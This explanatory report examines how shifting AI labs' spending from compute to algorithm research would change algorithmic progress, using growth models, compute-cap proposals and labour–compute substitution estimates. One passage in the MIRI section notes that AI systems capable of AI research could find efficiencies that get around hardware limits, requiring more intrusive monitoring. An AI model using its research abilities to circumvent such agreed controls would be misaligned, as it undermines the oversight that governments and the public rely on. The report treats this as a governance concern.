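# How moving spending from compute to algorithm research would change algorithmic progress

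## What would be moved, and how algorithmic progress is produced

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, whether through better training methods or better data. Developers can make systems more capable through algorithmic progress or by buying more computing hardware, or "compute", and training larger models on it for longer. Frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for both from one budget. How would algorithmic progress change if these companies moved some of the money, chips or staff now devoted to scale into algorithm research?

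Some policy proposals would cap the largest training runs, which might lead companies to shift effort to efficiency research. Forecasters who expect chip purchases to slow have to decide whether algorithmic progress would slow too. Published views on how moving spending from compute to algorithm research would affect that progress range from a marked speed-up to a severalfold slowdown. They differ partly because people have different transfers of spending in mind, and partly because people disagree about how research uses chips and staff to produce better algorithms.

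### Effective compute

Researchers measure both routes on one scale using effective compute, which is the physical computation in a model's final training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. Suppose a laboratory trained last year's model with 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations used to measure compute). This year it can afford four times as many, and its researchers have found methods that reach last year's performance with a third of the computation. The new run uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the laboratory would have needed 12 × 10^25 FLOP to get the same model with last year's methods. That larger number is the run's effective compute, and the factor of three is the compute-equivalent gain of the new methods.

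Both factors are fairly close to common estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms account for about 44 per cent of the twelvefold rise in the example, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a similar split for image recognition over the preceding decade, with about 45 per cent of progress coming from compute, 45 per cent from algorithms and 10 per cent from larger datasets.

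Multiplying the two factors makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. But some methods are scale-dependent, with gains that grow with the size of the run, so part of measured algorithmic progress comes from the growth of compute.

### The measured pace

The early measurements came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 published models and found that the compute required to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to over a hundred systems and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, became the standard reference for language models. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance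 falls by two-thirds each year.

Later estimates vary but are mostly higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, compares them. Ho led two of the studies it covers, the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale. The others, both from 2025, are an analysis by Aaron Scher and a forecasting paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds findings from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-ran old and new methods side by side.

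| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median), 20× (overall judgement) | 2× to 200× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 1.5× at small scale, 2.5× at the frontier | |
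| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Much of the scatter in the estimates comes from thin data. An estimate needs a model's training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date, and companies have published little about compute since 2024. Analysts who draw a line through the few models at one level of ability can get absurd slopes. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which, taken at face value, implies a gain of 5^12 a year. The Rosetta Stone paper calls its own direct-observation method "quite unreliable". Erdil and Besiroglu also found that choosing an easy or a hard performance threshold can change the estimate by about a factor of ten.

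Fitted statistical models avoid some of this noise but add assumptions. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill objected that this could badly distort the result, perhaps overstating the growth rate by as much as nine times, and Ho concedes that the objection is potentially devastating.

There is also disagreement about what to count. The 2024 study covers pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later post-training that produces reasoning models. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, argues that learning algorithms in the narrow sense have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. That estimate excludes the Transformer, the network design behind today's language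 models, and the tuning of its settings. Better data may account for much of the rest of the progress.

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, allows a rough check. Training it cost about $43,000, and a modern recipe called nanochat matches it for $73, a 600-fold saving. The same essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, of which better data may account for a factor of 8, is equivalent to a little under 2× a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's error rate fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Both figures are for a small model, and Gundlach and colleagues would expect slower gains for small models than at the frontier.

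Threefold a year is a defensible working figure, and Cunningham and colleagues use it in their calibration, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Four transfers that go by one name

"Moving spending from compute to algorithms" can describe at least four different changes, each with different effects on the two main inputs to algorithm research. These inputs are research labour, which includes AI systems that do the work of human researchers, and experiment compute, which is the computation used for trial runs that test ideas.

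In the most literal version, a laboratory buys fewer chips and pays more salaries. Research labour then grows by a smaller percentage than the spending on it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, assumes in its central case that 10 per cent more money yields about 3.5 per cent more research labour. If the forgone chips would have run experiments, research also loses some compute as it gains labour. Whether the added labour can make up for that loss is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of the same statistical model.

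A laboratory can also leave its payroll alone and move chips from final training runs to experiments. There is less room for this than one might expect. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and in all three cases most research compute spending already went to something other than the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024 Epoch AI put the share of final runs at about a tenth. Moving the whole of that tenth would raise experiment compute by a ninth, or 11 per cent, and would leave the company with nothing new to release. (These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares of actual computation differ.)

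A smaller final training run is not evidence that a company has cut back on compute. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

A laboratory can move people from engineering to algorithm research without changing its budget. Much of the engineering at a frontier laboratory supports scaling. When a company enlarges its cluster, the connections between chips become a bottleneck, and engineers work to keep the hardware busy. The essay on algorithmic progress gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 per cent of their theoretical speed, drop to 40 per cent after an expansion and return to 60 per cent after months of programming. If those programmers had worked on neural network design instead, research labour would have risen, but the new chips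 would have delivered a third less. Outsiders cannot tell how many people might be moved this way, because public headcounts do not separate researchers from engineers. Cunningham and colleagues include that split in the data they would like companies to release.

A cap on compute works through incentives. When scaling is no longer worthwhile, companies look for another use for their money and staff, such as algorithm research, which economists would call substitution between channels. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that laboratories short of chips have a motive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. But they also need compute to find out whether those ideas work at scale.

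The direction of research might change as well as its amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers have had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs while compute kept growing, and that a lasting limit on compute could give them one. A forecaster who worked on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) expects that projects with abundant labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments, a possibility the model omits. The effect would then depend largely on whether the limit covers experiments or only the largest final runs.

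### The law of motion

To get from a change in inputs to a change in algorithms, most quantitative work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of knowledge in general:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the efficiency of algorithms, so that a doubling of A halves the compute needed for the same performance, and dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
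- E is research effort, the combined input that research labour and experiment compute produce together.
- λ (lambda) measures how much more progress extra effort brings at a given moment. With λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress; a lower value means that researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.
- β (beta) measures how much harder further improvement becomes as algorithms get better. At β = 0 past success makes no difference to the proportional rate of growth. At β = 1 the same effort yields half the growth rate once algorithms are twice as good.
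- θ (theta) is a constant that fixes the units.

The equation is widely used, including in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Some versions count only labour in E. The DeepMind report acknowledges that this is a simplification, since experiments matter too.

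Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithms, θ × E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of algorithms. In the long run, algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. Economists call λ/β the returns to research, and one can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithms by the growth rate of effort.

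*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives figures for AI laboratories that can be used to estimate λ/β. In continuous yearly rates, compute grows at about 1.3, labour at 0.85 and algorithms at 1.1, which is the familiar threefold gain per year. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort and labour one third, effort grows at about 1.15 a year, and λ/β is roughly 0.95.

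### A gain in speed and a gain in level

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research labour and keeps its experiment compute unchanged. If labour has a weight of one third, research effort rises by 26 per cent, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. The increase is permanent, and effort otherwise grows as before. This example uses λ = 1 and λ/β = 0.95.

At first the growth rate of algorithms rises by the full 26 per cent, which turns a threefold yearly gain into a fourfold one. But better algorithms are harder to improve. As A rises above its old path, so does the term A^β in the denominator, and the growth rate falls back towards its original value. Efficiency still stays higher, settling at 1.26^0.95, or about 1.245, times what the laboratory would otherwise have had.

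| Time after the shift | Pace of progress | Efficiency relative to the old path | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4.0× a year | 1.00 | none |
| 6 months | 3.5× a year | 1.11 | 1.1 months |
| 1 year | 3.2× a year | 1.17 | 1.7 months |
| 2 years | 3.1× a year | 1.22 | 2.2 months |
| Long run | 3.0× a year | 1.245 | 2.4 months |

Doubling research staff thus eventually puts algorithms about ten weeks ahead. Research effort in this example was already growing more than threefold a year, so it would have risen by 26 per cent within 2.4 months anyway. The shift brings that increase forward, and algorithms end up following their old path 2.4 months early. The lead in months is therefore the same whether one assumes a threefold or a tenfold yearly gain in algorithms, provided one derives λ/β from the same growth rates.

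The same arithmetic applies to moving chips from final training runs to experiments. If this increased experiment compute by 11 per cent, effort would rise by 7 per cent, given a weight of two thirds on experiment compute, and the eventual lead would be about three weeks.

A lasting rise in the growth rate would require effort to grow faster indefinitely. Reallocation alone cannot cause this, because a share of a budget cannot exceed the whole. But reallocation can lower the growth rate. If a laboratory cuts its chip purchases so far that experiment compute grows more slowly from then on, total effort may also grow more slowly, in which case the early gain from extra staff eventually turns into a loss.

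The size of the gain in level depends heavily on λ/β. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, using the number of paper authors as the input. At those values, a 26 per cent rise in effort would make algorithms 1.3 to 1.55 times as good. The credible intervals run from 0.38 to 3.2, which widens the range to between 1.09 and 2.1 times.

The analysis so far has treated research effort as an outside input. But if better algorithms produce better AI systems, and those systems do research, part of each gain returns as additional effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They derive a figure of about 9 per cent from Anthropic engineers' reports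 of their own productivity. They consider even that very likely too high, though they expect the true figure to be rising. At 9 per cent, the feedback would more than double the eventual lead from a one-off shift in spending, but the lead would still level off. Above the 15 per cent threshold, the lead would keep widening, and the distinction between the speed and level of progress would no longer hold.

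Another concern is that all these estimates of λ/β come from years in which compute rose steeply. Chan and colleagues warn that larger training runs may have produced or made possible some of the gains attributed to research. If so, the ratio would be lower under fixed or slowly growing compute than the historical data suggest.

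## A cap on the largest training runs

Several proposals for slowing AI development would limit the computation used to train a single model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published a much more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers already train models well above that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25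 FLOP by 2025.

A cap would stop the growth of training compute, but its effect on AI progress also depends on what happens to algorithms. Some people have argued that algorithmic progress would continue as before, others that it would slow down, and others that it would speed up.

### If algorithms carry on as before

The simplest estimate treats compute and algorithms as independent. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the two contributed about equally to progress in image recognition. If training compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, each new level of ability takes about twice as long to reach. People who make this argument often add that doubling the time is the most a cap could achieve, because algorithms account for a larger share of progress on harder tasks. On this view, even a permanent cap would delay progress by years rather than decades.

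The argument assumes that researchers looking for more efficient methods mostly run many small experiments and extrapolate from the results, so they have a good idea of how a large run will turn out before they commit to it. A cap on the largest runs would not restrict the small experiments, and the chips for them would keep getting cheaper.

For language models, the shares are a little different. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Algorithms supply 42 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so a cap would slow progress to 42 per cent of its former speed. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the figure would be 60 per cent.

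A cap set below the frontier also imposes a one-off loss. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), developers trained the frontier models of 2025 with 10 to 100 times the compute that a 10^24 FLOP cap would allow. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, making up the difference would take two to four years. At the twentyfold rate that Scher favours in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would take 9 to 18 months.

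### If algorithms depend on compute

Critics reply that the half-speed estimate relies on mistaking a correlation for a cause. Studies of algorithmic progress do not count the compute that researchers used to find new methods. If compute had not become cheaper, many of those discoveries might never have happened, so compute's contribution must be larger than its measured share.

Suppose that chips had stopped improving in 2011, when a good graphics card was Nvidia's GTX 590 with 3 gigabytes of memory. If progress had then continued at half speed, researchers in 2023 would have been where they actually were in 2017, when a version of AlphaGo defeated the best human Go players. OpenAI would have released GPT-4 about a decade later, after training it on chips from 2011. It is hard to believe that researchers would have found the same methods in the same order, only more slowly.

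The critics suggest that a shortage of compute would hold back research in several ways. Researchers would do less of the trial and error that published papers leave out. They might spend their time on hand-made refinements that bring no lasting benefit. Good ideas might also go unnoticed because nobody could test them at a large enough scale to convince others. For example, by some accounts, the shortcut connections that later made very deep image networks practical date from 1989, when researchers could do little with them.

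Erdil and Besiroglu assume that better algorithms can make up for less compute at a constant rate. Most systems in their data used a typical amount of compute for their time, so the data provide little evidence about whether this assumption would hold if algorithms kept improving while training compute stood still.

One rough guess is that half of algorithmic progress depends on the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing entirely, overall progress would then lose the half that comes directly from compute and half of the rest, leaving a quarter of the original speed. More generally, the remaining speed is s × (1 − d), where s is the share of overall progress that comes from algorithms and d is the fraction of algorithmic progress lost when compute stops growing. The table assumes that training compute would otherwise have grown 4.5-fold a year.

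| Yearly gain from algorithms before the cap | Speed left if algorithms carry on (d = 0) | Speed left if half their progress is lost (d = 0.5) | Yearly gain needed to offset the cap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 42% | 21% | 13.5× |
| 4.5× (equal shares) | 50% | 25% | 20× |
| 10× | 60% | 30% | 45× |

Nobody has measured d, although the AI Futures model also gives a roughly fourfold delay for one assumed freeze date. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different policies in mind. The 2011 thought experiment freezes all compute, including the chips researchers use for experiments, and a high d is plausible there. A cap on individual training runs would let laboratories keep buying chips for experiments, so d should be lower.

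Algorithmic progress would probably continue under a cap, but more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues' *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to scale-dependent methods, whose savings would stop growing under a cap. Laboratories would also lose some of the benefits of better models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post about whether progress would surge after a cap ended, notes that more capable models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers and may speed up research directly. With weaker models to sell, a laboratory might have less money for experiments, even if no law restricted them.

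### If the cap redirects effort to algorithms

Some people expect a cap to move enough money and attention into algorithm research to keep algorithmic progress steady or even speed it up.

AI Impacts is sceptical that a cap would speed up algorithmic progress, and considers three ways it could. Staff who had worked on scaling could move to algorithm research, which AI Impacts calls "kind of plausible", though it doubts that research labour is so interchangeable. Laboratories could move money, but lack of money probably isn't what limits their algorithm research. Or they could have been making less algorithmic progress than they were able to, but then it is unclear why they had held back. AI Impacts adds that laboratories might turn to products first, and to algorithms only once the easy product improvements had run out.

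Moving existing resources would not be enough to cancel out a cap. In the table's threefold case, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.4 times as fast. If research labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as in the earlier examples, and experiment compute does not change, a laboratory would need about 13 times as many researchers. Even that would work only briefly, because algorithms get harder to improve as they get better. Chips freed from final training runs would help only a little.

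In *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) reached a similar conclusion about a slowdown with different causes. They expected rising costs, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors to end the rapid growth of compute, and judged that improvements in hardware and algorithmic efficiency were "unlikely to fully offset" the slowdown. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, while the computation used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. Researchers were already trying to improve efficiency when they achieved the 25-fold saving, so they would have had to improve it much faster to make up for lost compute.

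Those numbers make algorithms look less important than more recent estimates do. A 25-fold gain in six years is about 1.7× a year, or a fifth of the combined progress from algorithms and compute on a logarithmic scale. Estimates for language models are mostly higher, and training compute has grown much more slowly on average since 2010 than the trend Lohn and Musser extrapolated. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to speed up less to compensate for a cap than it appeared in 2022, but an increase from 3× to 13.5× a year would still be extraordinary.

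Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a cap could also change which algorithms researchers look for. A team with a fixed limit would value a method that saves a lot of computation in small runs even if it saves none in large ones, while a team that expects to have twice as much compute next year would have little use for it. Methods designed for large models often perform worse than older ones when scaled down.

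Laboratories may therefore have passed over methods that would be useful under a cap. If those methods together cut the compute needed at the permitted scale by a factor of three, they would equal a year of ordinary progress. This would be a one-off gain, and progress would slow again once researchers had used all of them.

A bolder version of the argument is that laboratories would find fundamentally more efficient methods, which would also work better at large scale. Its supporters give two examples, neither very persuasive. One is RWKV, an alternative to the Transformer that takes less computation to run but that large laboratories have mostly ignored. Its savings come mainly from running a finished model, not from training it, and may not carry over to models with more than 100 billion parameters. The other is that developers were slow to adopt less precise arithmetic, which saves computation,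 but this was partly because they had to wait for chips that supported it.

It would also be odd for laboratories that spend billions of dollars on chips to overlook methods that save a great deal of computation, especially since such methods should need little computation to test. Supporters of the argument answer that researchers are paid to deliver small, dependable improvements and have little reason to pursue ideas that will probably fail. This may be true of many employees, but very large gains would remain undiscovered only if it were true of every well-funded competitor.

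A feared shortage has changed the direction of research at least once. Lohn and Musser describe the focus on parallel computing, which made the growth of AI compute possible, as largely a response to the expected end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of a single chip's computing power. Researchers then found ways to use more chips, but doing so would not get around a cap on total training compute. Lohn and Musser also expected a slowdown to push researchers towards specialised applications such as AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures that needed only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's AI chips. Work on such applications would do little to make general-purpose models more efficient.

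### How much compute past discoveries used

Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, looked at how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations in the two models, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the chips. Training the models in the original Transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips.

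He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. Either capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 or restricting researchers to eight Nvidia H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them. His appendix lists the following counts for other limits.

| Limit on total computation per innovation | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
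| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |

So all 36 would have been possible under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's cap. MIRI's cap is looser than the limits in the table because it applies to each training run separately, whereas Barnett added up all the runs in a paper. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

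A limit on hardware would block different innovations than a limit on operations would. Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Researchers could check whether the answers were still right without training a whole model, but they often needed many chips to test the speed. One method for spreading training across a large cluster used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

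Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Chip performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. Based on the dates in the appendix, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 23 of the 28 innovations introduced before 2024, but only one of the eight from 2024 itself. If the trend continues, the typical innovation that requires training will use about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap that would have had little effect on past research could become a serious restriction. Some of the recent increase may reflect DeepSeek's habit of testing its own methods at large scale, since five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

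Published papers also leave out most failed experiments, as well as later tests of whether a method still works in larger models, so Barnett's figures underestimate the compute researchers actually used. The table gives a rough sense of how much this matters. If the true amounts were ten times as high, a 10^24 FLOP limit would have allowed 29 of the 36 innovations, and if they were a hundred times as high, 24. But researchers facing a limit would probably use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

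A bigger difficulty is that the catalogue gives every innovation equal weight. The Transformer counts the same as a minor improvement in how a model divides text into pieces. Barnett suggests that future work estimate each innovation's compute-equivalent gain. His sample also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It cannot settle the argument about 2011 either, because a small experiment done when compute is abundant may owe its success to much larger earlier experiments. Still, the catalogue makes it hard to argue that algorithm research would stop just because nobody could train a model above 10^24 FLOP.

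### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Because algorithms could keep improving under a cap, MIRI's draft agreement restricts algorithm research too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because if only compute or only algorithms were limited, AI could still become more capable through the other.

The first of their three concerns is steady algorithmic progress, which they estimate at threefold a year. The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. At full use, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so breaking the cap with unmonitored chips would be impractical. But if algorithms improve threefold, a cluster a third of the size can produce the same model. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and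 eventually ordinary computers.

That point could arrive quickly. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. The table shows how long it would take for 16 H100s' worth of capability to fit on smaller hardware.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time until one H100 is enough | Time until a consumer computer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (half the usual pace) | 5 years | 7 to 9 years |
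| 3× | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 20× | 11 months | 16 to 20 months |

The slowest row is based on the assumption that a cap would halve algorithmic progress. Even then, inspectors would have to worry about home computers within a decade, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Their case for restricting research therefore doesn't depend on algorithms continuing to improve at their current rate.

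Another concern is that a sudden breakthrough could undermine the agreement with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. They also worry that forms of AI other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

AI systems that can do AI research are a further risk. They could supply research labour without any new training run, and they could find more efficient algorithms that make up for restrictions on hardware. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable of doing such research. They warned that once capable models exist, an agreement would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

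Enforcing a research ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose interviews, whistleblower protections and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that training runs permitted under the cap used only approved methods, which would help enforce the ban because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of restricted research.

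Versions of the proposal differ in which research they restrict. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would increase capability or efficiency. That would cover most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The agreement that MIRI summarises covers only methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. Under that wording, researchers might still be free to make small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested gave small savings, which together came to less than tenfold. But a tenfold saving would let one or two H100s do the work of 16, which is the agreement's limit.

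## A laboratory that moves money from chips to researchers

A laboratory can choose to buy fewer chips and hire more researchers even without a cap. Suppose it spends 80 units of money a year on experiment compute and 20 on researchers, and then moves 10 units from compute to researchers. Spending on compute falls by an eighth, to 70, and spending on researchers rises by half, to 30. Depending on the assumptions, the laboratory's research effort could rise by a quarter or fall by an eighth.

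### One budget, three answers

Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function:

research effort = compute^(1−a) × labour^a

The exponents are elasticities. If a is 0.67, one per cent more labour raises research effort by 0.67 per cent, and one per cent more compute raises it by 0.33 per cent.

If the laboratory can hire people as good as its present staff at the same pay, it will have 1.5 times as many researchers. With that value of a, this multiplies research effort by 1.5^0.67, or 1.31. The laboratory will also have 0.875 times as much compute, which multiplies effort by 0.875^0.33, or 0.96. The product is 1.26, so research effort rises by 26 per cent.

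If there is nobody suitable to hire, the extra 10 units only raise the pay of the existing researchers. Labour stays the same and compute still falls by an eighth, so effort falls by about 4 per cent.

The result is worse if compute is a strict bottleneck, meaning that the researchers already have more ideas than they have the compute to test. Hiring more people then only lengthens the wait for chips, and research effort falls in proportion to compute, by 12.5 per cent.

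None of these outcomes would transform the pace of AI progress. At the OpenAI growth rates used earlier, the 26 per cent gain would eventually put algorithms about 12 weeks ahead of their old path, and the 12.5 per cent loss would put them about five weeks behind it.

### Where the exponent of 0.67 comes from

The 26 per cent gain depends on a labour exponent of 0.67, but Ho and Whitfill estimated 0.67 as the exponent for compute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They reasoned that in a competitive market, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 per cent. A second calculation, which counted only research staff, included their equity and used a broader definition of research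 spending, gave about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two shares to get 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for labour.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites this estimate but attaches the 0.67 to labour, apparently by mistake. The swap hardly affects the paper's own forecasts, which are mainly about the growth of compute, but it makes a big difference to the budget example. With a labour exponent of 0.33, hiring 50 per cent more researchers raises effort by 14 per cent, the loss of compute lowers it by 9 per cent, and the net gain is only 4.5 per cent.

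Even that small gain is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's two figures for the compute share imply labour exponents of 0.41 and 0.25. The transfer raises research effort by 9 per cent at 0.41 and barely changes it at 0.25. With an exponent below 0.25, the transfer lowers research effort, even if all the money is spent on hiring new researchers at the old rate of pay.

OpenAI's labour share may have been lower than 0.25. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, not counting final training runs. If all of that counts as experiment compute, labour's share is about 0.13, and the transfer would lower research effort by 6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the $700 million for salaries excludes equity but includes people who do no research.

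Figures for Anthropic also point to a labour share well below two thirds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries, marketing and everything else. Even if researchers had received all of it, their share of research spending would have been 41 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

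So these budgets give little support to a labour exponent of 0.67, although some AI researchers' guesses about how they would cope with less compute imply an exponent of about 0.6.

### How well researchers can stand in for experiments

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily one input can replace the other. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, leaves this open:

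F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and 1−γ is the weight on labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

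When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with enough of one could manage with very little of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much progress more of the other can produce. As σ approaches zero, the scarcer input becomes a strict bottleneck.

The table shows the formula's results for the transfer of 10 units, assuming the money buys 50 per cent more researchers. The labour weights are elasticities before the transfer, and the bottom row is for the case where compute is the scarce input.

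| Elasticity of substitution | Labour weight 0.20 | Labour weight 0.33 | Labour weight 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | −1% | +7% | +28% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | −2.5% | +4.5% | +26% |
| 0.7 | −3.5% | +3% | +24% |
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | −12.5% | −12.5% | −12.5% |

For a transfer of this size, the weight on labour matters more than the elasticity of substitution, unless the elasticity is close to zero, as it is in one estimate.

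Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity from laboratories' own choices, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for permanent differences between companies. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

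Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the current best ones, and these tests take more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu define the number of these near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant. The constant accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

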